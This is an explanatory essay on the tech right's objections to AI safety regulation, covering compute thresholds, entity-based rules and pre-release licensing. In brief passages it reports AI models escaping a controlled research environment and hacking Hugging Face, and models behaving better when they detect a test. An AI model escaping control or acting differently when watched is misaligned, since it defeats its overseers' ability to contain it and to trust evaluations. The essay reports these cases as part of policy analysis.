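# The tech right's critique of AI safety regulation

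## Who are the critics, and what has the AI safety movement asked for?

The tech right is a loose group of technology investors, officials and policy writers on the American right who favour fast development and light regulation of artificial intelligence. Its members have argued for several years with the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, non-profits, donors and some company staff who want policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control. By 2026 the argument was taking place in Congress, several state legislatures and the White House, where some of the critics had held office.

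Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to do that many.

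The United States has had little federal law on any of this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, writes that the joke is now less true in California but still holds at the federal level.

### The critics and their posts

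David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, is the most visible of these critics. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ended, Reuters reported. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside volunteers, with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among the panel's first 13 members; nearly all the others were current or former chief executives of technology companies. Marc Andreessen, general partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is also a member.

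Sriram Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until the end of June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026). He helped shape the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. When he stepped down, he planned to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, 2026).

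The other two come from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington. Samuel Hammond is its chief economist and directs its work on AI policy. His recent articles include one on tightening export controls and one urging readers to take AI consciousness seriously (Hammond, 2026), which suggests he doesn't think the technology is hype.

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan during five months in the White House, and then a senior fellow at FAI. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 as Head of Strategic Futures. Graves and Bodach (2026), FAI's two senior executives, announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* that he would stay on as a non-resident senior fellow. His team at OpenAI covers legislative proposals and the company's internal governance, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical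 of such moves. Ball is still free to write publicly, but his statements since joining probably deserve somewhat less weight where OpenAI has a stake in the answer. Sacks and Andreessen also have interests at stake, as investors.

### Two kinds of doubt

These critics hold different views of AI. Sacks and Andreessen think that fears of catastrophe are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in September 2026 (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Andreessen had also described the fears as a panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that software has no goals of its own and so no wish to kill anyone.

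Sacks's reasons have more to do with markets. In August 2025, he expected start-ups to build many specialised products on top of general models and open-source models to hold back any monopoly, so that no single superintelligence would capture everything (Fortune, 2025). He also sees a risk in delay. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his estimate that the United States leads China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation.

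The market picture is a decent answer to the fear of one runaway system, but a weaker one to the risk that many competing models might share a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Sacks seems to partly accept this, since he likened Anthropic's Mythos model to a cyber weapon in the same June 2026 interview.

His preferred remedy is product liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm its defective product causes. Courts enforce this duty after the harm occurs. For example, a driver hurt by badly designed brakes can sue the carmaker. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wished, and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

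Sacks also distrusts the motives behind the warnings. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping out their rivals. Established taxi companies do this when they persuade a city to cap the number of cabs. A year later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports, he suggested that a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

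Ball and Hammond start from nearly the opposite forecast. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people worried about AI risk, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was over 80%, maybe 90%. He put the chance of a model going rogue and turning on humanity quite low, though not zero. His reason was that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, so an AI seeking power would do better by creating economic value than by starting a war. He also doubted scenarios of overnight takeover, because connecting AI to the physical world takes time. Some nuclear submarines now in service, for example, will not retire until the 2050s.

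One objection to the argument about incentives is that trade suits a conqueror that needs other people's work, and an AI system that could do that work itself might not need them. Ball partly concedes a similar point when he describes futures in which AI does nearly all cognitive labour, a few people collect rents, and the rest have little left to offer one another. He also takes misuse seriously. In response to the suggestion that the law could hold a terrorist liable for a pandemic, he said sarcastically that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. Product liability would fall on the developer instead, but it too applies mostly after the damage is done.

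Ball nonetheless opposes most of the proposed regulation because, he said, "regulation invites path dependency": rules written before anyone understands the problem may lock in a bad arrangement and help cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. His example was open-source AI, which could turn out to check the power of the AI companies. Arena Magazine's January 2025 essay *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* belongs to the same strand. It predicts very powerful AI soon, complains that no other general-purpose technology arrived amid such obsession with its risks, and warns that restrictions would bind law-abiding users while criminals ignored them. It also grants that most people agree "some guardrails will be needed".

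In practice, the camps differ in what they will accept. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (June 2026), Ball spoke well of the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois. He was alarmed by a government monopoly over frontier AI, with officials testing models the public does not know exist against standards they cannot disclose. In *95 Theses on AI* (2024), Hammond likewise called most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature, but thought oversight of the leading laboratories prudent.

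Libertarian think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute share many of these objections, above all to any rule that makes innovators ask permission first. Populist conservatives often reject them. Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon fought a 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states regulating AI. Ball thinks "AI doomers" fit in better on the political right than on the left.

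### What the movement has asked for

The requests form a rough ladder, from publishing a document to stopping work altogether.

1. Publication of safety plans. A transparency law makes developers publish such plans and report incidents but does not require approval before release. State senator Scott Wiener proposed California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 and is the standard example. New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws of their own.

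2. Incident reports. The developer must tell the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong, for instance when a model slips out of its makers' control. Assembly member Alex Bores put this duty into New York's RAISE Act. It is law there and in California.

3. Outside audits. Someone other than the developer checks whether it does what its plan says. The non-profit Fathom has promoted "independent verification organizations" for the job. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model, without obliging them to bring any in. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models does provide for outside evaluation, but companies sign that code voluntarily.

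4. Binding standards. Here a government decides what counts as safe enough and penalises developers who fall short. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, asked for this in the summer of 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* complains that no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is fair as a description of American law. The EU's AI Act goes further, and since August 2025 has obliged makers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks".

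5. Licences. Licensing means that nobody may train or release a model until a government body has approved it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States before the Food and Drug Administration says yes. The Center for AI Policy, another Washington group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have set up an agency to issue permits for the most dangerous systems. No American statute does this. China comes nearest, with a security assessment and registration for many public chatbots, although the main concern there is what the chatbots say.

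6. A pause. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No country has made a pause law.

Some proposals fall between these levels of regulation. ARI wants models tested before public release, and "a fair and clearly defined procedure" for blocking a release in the most serious cases. This is much stricter than a transparency requirement but less strict than licensing, because a developer who meets the standards would not need permission for each release.

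Advocates disagree about how far regulation should go. ARI argues for going beyond transparency because voluntary promises have failed. It says all three of the top companies have dropped or sidestepped their own safety pledges within the past two years, and no outside rule prevented them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants regulation, but says the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones. In November 2026, proposals in California went further, to include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports these proposals, and also reports that some people in the movement have given up hope of any policy solution arriving in time.

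There is also disagreement about whether states or the federal government should make the rules. Congress could preempt state laws such as SB 53, meaning that federal law would override them. ARI would accept only narrow preemption, and only in exchange for a strong federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum that states could presumably exceed.

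Advocates also disagree about which part of government they would trust with the job. The Commerce Department already has a body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Anyone who wants binding standards has to explain how the body that sets them would resist such pressure. Even people who reject Ball's conclusions have some reason here to share his worry about concentrated state power.

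### Matching an objection to its target

The AI safety movement has made six different requests, so a criticism can be right about one and wrong about another. Checking a criticism fairly means quoting it, reading the proposal it targets, and then looking at what happened.

Sacks complained in August 2026 that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn quotes him as saying it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. The objection about queues is a serious one against a licensing agency. It also has some force against ARI's plan, since testing before release takes time and testers may be scarce. It doesn't apply to SB 53, which lets a developer publish its documents and release its model without waiting for anyone.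 The claim about China needs qualifying because, as Kahn notes, China's existing rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones.

In June 2026, two months before Sacks wrote, an order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to take its Mythos-class models offline, and officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Sacks feared that a new agency would cause delays, but the administration had already caused them without one, and it had published no standard that a developer could meet to end them.

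## Does training compute show which models need regulating?

In June 2026 federal officials chose which models to hold back one at a time. A statute instead has to describe the models or companies it covers, including models nobody has built yet. Most frontier AI laws do this with a compute threshold, such as California's 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties begin. Ball and Sacks both object to these thresholds. Ball worries mostly that they miss dangerous models, and Sacks that they cover harmless companies.

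### How a threshold works

Developers can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers that they choose before they start:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the usual American one of 10^26.

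The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was provisional, because the Commerce Department could replace it with other technical conditions. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but state laws use the same threshold. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 with both this threshold and a cost test, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature used the threshold again in SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also has it.

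The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found about 20 models above the European threshold at the end of 2024 and none known to be above the American one, which was ten times higher.

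Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. The fullest critique of them is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Ball wrote with Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House. The paper points out that no research singles out 10^26 as a level of catastrophic risk. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended that threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

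### Compute and danger

Thresholds use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and the harm it could do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning that they make smaller errors in predicting text. This relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds, but they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

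OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed how crude a measure training compute is. The company had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

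*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, provided newer evidence in December 2026. It compared many models' loss after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with the finished models' capability. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149.

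The comparison is rough. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from different test settings. The OpenAI models at least share one company's measure of loss. Kaplan was arguing about using loss as a limit to slow development, but a threshold that counted only pre-training compute would have much the same weakness.

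Danger also depends on more than capability. Kaplan reported four Claude models' scores on an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the score fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, the models with the most pre-training behaved best. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to notice that it was being tested. A well-behaved model can still be dangerous if people misuse it, so the result doesn't reverse the case for thresholds, but it makes it harder to treat compute as a general measure of risk.

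Some risks have little to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

None of this rules out a threshold used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. As Ball and Ramakrishnan say, the law uses proxies all the time. A screening rule can flag some harmless models without burdening developers much, as long as the duty that follows is modest. It fails if it misses most of the models it was meant to find, which is the subject of the next objection.

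### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years (10^26 ÷ 6^3). Sixty chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could finish that in a little over three months.

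This probably overstates how fast capability reaches small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain that a laboratory measures on its largest models therefore won't carry over in full to a run 200 times smaller. But even if the compute requirement fell only threefold a year, it would drop to about 4 × 10^24 operations in three years, well below both the American and the European thresholds.

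Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, by Heim and Koessler's estimate. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing others as dangerous as those it was written for. Regulators could lower the threshold to account for more efficient algorithms, or raise it because experience shows that the models it covers are mostly harmless and because ever smaller firms can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler list reasons for each and concede that the right direction isn't obvious.

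So algorithmic progress will make any fixed compute threshold outdated. Regular updates can keep a threshold useful, but they would have to come quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress.

### Distillation and extra computing at the time of use

Developers distil a large model by training a smaller model on its outputs. The smaller model gets much of the benefit of the larger model's training without repeating it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold, so a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations might match a model trained without distillation using 10^26. They found that neither Biden's order nor the AI Act made clear whether to account for distillation when the larger model was below the compute threshold.

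Legislators can largely address distillation in how they draft the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Such a clause works well when a company distils its own model, but less well when an outsider distils it by sending it a great many questions, since the outsider may be abroad or hard to find.

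Computing at the time of use is a harder problem. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have longer to work, so a user can make up for less training by paying for more computing per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate from the experiments they reviewed that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less computing in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform roughly like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing in training.

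The user pays this price for every answer, so it limits some dangers more than others. Suppose an ordinary answer costs ten cents and the extra effort raises that a thousandfold, to $100. No company would spend that on each of a million routine questions, but a criminal looking for one way into a bank's network might.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take this computing into account when they apply a threshold. Developers would probably struggle to do so before release, because customers decide how much to use. The main alternative to a compute threshold is testing what a model can do, but the results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving with far more computing per task than they had in training, so a tester who finds nothing alarming after spending $1,000 still doesn't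 know what the same model could do for $100,000.

This objection to a training threshold is more basic than the one about distillation. A better-drafted law can cover distilled models, but a count of training operations cannot include decisions people make after training.

### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Before the disclosure, a defender of the 10^26 line could tell critics that the problem was theoretical because the best models surely used far more compute. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above the line.

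Whether a broader count would bring those models back within the law depends first on what each law includes. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Biden's order counted fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after pre-training. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 adds the computing used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer to that of the original training run. The AI Act goes furthest, because one of its recitals (explanatory passages) also includes the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

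Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting fine-tuning toward a model's training compute. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many companies might fine-tune the same model, so counting it would add work for little gain. That was reasonable at the time. But by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after pre-training, and they expected the share to rise. SB 53's broader definition, which includes fine-tuning, now looks like the better choice.

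However, these models are below 10^26 even counting post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that the company's figure already includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

"Most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that Fable 5 used around 3 × 10^26. If that's right, the threshold still covers the models that most alarmed the government in 2026, but not cheaper models that are nearly as capable.

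SB 53 bases some duties on the company and others on the individual model. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it also passes a revenue test, it must publish a general safety framework. The report that accompanies a release is required only for models above the threshold. So if any Claude model has crossed it, Anthropic remains under the law but can release models below the threshold without that report. Anthropic publishes similar reports anyway, so the legal duty adds little. A new company that matched the most capable models without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

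According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. Sacks objected when a bill drafted by the company circulated in Congress in October. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

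Kaplan's statement four days later undercuts that comparison. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above the proposed line, if they are above it at all. But Sacks may well be right about where the line would end up. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, which cost a little over $8 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will probably fall. A compute threshold low enough to catch today's frontier models will therefore also catch many start-ups, unless the law also considers company size. Sacks seems open to something of this kind, as he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

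### The case for keeping compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an initial filter, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. A model above the threshold would come to the government's attention and undergo tests, and the results would determine any further precautions. They read Biden's order and the AI Act as mostly following this design. Critics who object that compute can't be used to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones are therefore disputing a claim that the main defenders of thresholds didn't make.

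Training compute works well as a filter because it is easy to measure early. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works. Better measures of danger, such as tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, can't be used until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of models. They add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

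A model's training compute is getting harder to calculate, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or the computing used to make synthetic data, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. Each question has several sensible answers, so two states with the same 10^26 threshold could count differently, and a model could be covered in one state and exempt in the other. A company near the threshold would also have a reason to pick whichever method kept its model below it. These are real problems, but a law can settle most of them with definitions, and they matter less for a model far above or below the threshold.

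Defenders also point out that governments can update the threshold, though some laws make this much easier than others. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and can also decide that a particular model below it poses systemic risk. The second power is valuable because it lets officials regulate an efficient, dangerous model without also regulating every other model trained with the same amount of compute. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. If the appropriate threshold falls sixfold a year, a legislature that acts one year late leaves the legal threshold six times too high.

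### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, meaning rules triggered by a developer's size or spending instead of by the features of any one model. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Congress could choose a different sum, count only spending on computing, or require a company to meet both a spending test and a compute test.

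American law already treats banks and insurers much this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a sound product risky. Drugs, by contrast, stay the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine.

Regulating companies instead of models would avoid much of the need to decide which models a law covers. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under a company-based law, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report any big decision that couldn't wait for the next deadline. The same law could cover how companies protect training secrets and vet staff.

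Kaplan wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If frontier companies still need huge budgets while their individual training runs shrink, a company's total spending is a better sign of whether it is at the frontier than the size of any one run.

Regulation with a spending trigger can be light or heavy. The duties could range from publishing a few documents to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear plants do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which would be best. Sacks could accept their trigger and still oppose almost all the duties advocates would attach to it.

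A spending threshold also has gaps. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Courts and regulators can counter this by, for example, treating companies under common control as one, and with so few firms involved the split would be easy to spot. A rich company with mediocre models would also have to comply, which wastes some effort but does little harm.

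The small firm with a dangerous model is a much bigger problem. A company of 40 people that spent $20 million on a model unusually good at designing viruses would be far below the spending trigger, and also below 10^26 operations. Biden's order partly addressed this by setting a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A law could combine a spending trigger for large developers with similar special rules, or with a power like the Commission's to designate individual models. Either would help if officials knew about the model in time.

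Neither would be enough if dangerous capabilities became cheap and common. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for that case. Strict controls on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. If sixty chips and three months were enough to train such a model, any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many university laboratories.

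## Should governments license frontier models before release?

Short of a pause, the strictest duty a law can place on developers above its threshold is to get a licence. Several early AI safety proposals were licensing schemes. Most of the leading ones from 2026 aren't, though the tech right often describes AI safety proposals that way.

### How a licence would work

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill is the most detailed example. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), which reviews the bill section by section, describes a new federal agency that would sort AI systems by how much concern they raise. Developers could build the weakest systems freely. A developer using more than 10^24 operations to train a model would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and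 apply for permits.

The process would then go roughly as follows.

1. Application. The company asks for a permit. The bill has separate permits for hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (its trained parameters) and for deployment. A substantial change to the model or to its users means a new application.

2. Tests. The company submits evidence that the model is safe, such as results on whether it could help someone make a bioweapon, and a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down. The agency can demand outside audits as well.

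3. Decision. Officials score the application against a list of factors and say yes or no. Until they say yes, the company can't go ahead.

4. Conditions. A permit can come with requirements, for instance a limit on computing, watermarks or compulsory insurance.

5. Appeal. A company that disagrees with a refusal can generally ask an American agency to reconsider and then sue. Courts can overturn arbitrary decisions, but they tend to defer to an agency on technical questions, and the product usually stays off the market in the meantime.

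The bill also had a fast track, with a form of less than two pages, for specialised systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

Some other rules look like licences but work differently. The easiest difference to spot is that, under a licence, the model stays unreleased if officials do nothing.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a registration rule, which lets a developer proceed once it has filed its papers. A large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a fee, and pays $10,000 a day if it does. The rule differs from a licence because nobody has to judge the model, and the statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

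A mandatory testing law requires a developer to examine its model or let others do so. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, for instance, would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Unless such a law also sets a pass mark, a developer can release a model that did badly on the tests.

An emergency power lets officials stop a model when they have evidence of serious danger. If they do nothing, the release goes ahead.

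Supporters of licensing like it because a model stays unreleased until an agency approves it. The developer has to show that the model is safe, and an agency short of staff or evidence will err on the side of caution. This matters most for harms that can't be undone, such as a pandemic. Critics dislike this default because it lets an agency stop a product just by being slow.

### The case against a gatekeeper

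Sacks's remark about "a DMV for AI" came out of an argument over Anthropic in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on *All-In*, and Amodei answered on X. Kahn reports that Amodei thought Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as slowing technology, while people elsewhere saw it as restraining companies. He called both views too simple and wrote that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then wrote about the DMV and its queues, and added that his side thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

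Amodei's reply is right, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks. Two months earlier, Amodei had proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs before passengers can fly in them. Sacks therefore had some reason to think Amodei wanted a regulator to approve models before release.

One objection to licensing is that officials don't know enough to set the standards. Amodei partly agrees in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026). He accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He thinks rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main risks, which is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. But he now considers the risks clear enough to test for, citing the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's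 Mythos model.

That is a reasonable answer for computer hacking, where a tester can watch a model break into a system. It's weaker for loss of control, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. The Center for AI Policy's bill left the problem to an agency. Its factors for a training permit included whether the developer had a theory predicting how the model's abilities would develop, but it mostly left open what score an applicant would need. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* raises the concern that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved.

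Sacks talks of queues because he objects to delay. Frontier models face new competition within months, so a company may earn much of a model's value soon after release. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, or about $180 million a day. The company could keep selling its older models while a new one was under review. But if the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a 60-day wait would cost the company about $1.1 billion in revenue. If the model would have led the market for only six months, the wait would take up a third of that time.

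Such a cost can still be worth paying. If we count only the lost revenue, a delay of that size breaks even when the tests have a little over a 1% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster. Very few models will carry a risk like that, so the calculation is an argument for a short check on the most capable models and against long reviews of every model above a low compute threshold. It leaves out customers' losses from waiting, which could be large if they would have used the model to fix security holes.

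Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter them, are hard to license under any system. A deployment permit in the 2024 bill would cover one version of a model and particular users. A developer that publishes weights can't know who will use them or what they will change, and can't withdraw the model if the agency reverses its decision. Strict conditions would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the most capable open models. Advocates of licensing can reply that irreversible releases are the most worth checking beforehand. I think both points are right, and a legislator who wants licences has to accept far fewer open-weight releases at the frontier.

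Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a version of this argument well before the current dispute, though not from the right. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) supported the European Union's plans to regulate high-risk uses of AI but opposed licences for developing models. Howard argued that no one can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, those companies will too, and everyone else will have a strong reason to steal the weights. He added that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

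Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. An incident in July 2026 undermines that claim. Kahn reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is also a problem for supporters of licensing, since a permit for public release would have come too late to prevent it. Only a rule covering training or internal use could have helped, and such a rule would regulate much more of a company's daily work.

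The remaining objection is political, and I find it the most persuasive. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) criticised the Trump administration for considering government review of models before release. An official who controls a company's access to its customers can ask for favours. The official might first require that a model refuse to help build cyber weapons, and later require the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

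Loesel's example is China, which began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public chatbots in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics, which turned the registry into a licensing system. The 2024 American bill was open to similar abuse because it scored applicants partly on their reputation. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* warns that officials could use this factor to refuse a permit to Elon Musk or to shut out newcomers.

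Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called that bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would make people get government permission before they speak. His argument depends on courts treating the release of a model as speech. If they did, licences would be hard to defend legally, however well Congress drafted them.

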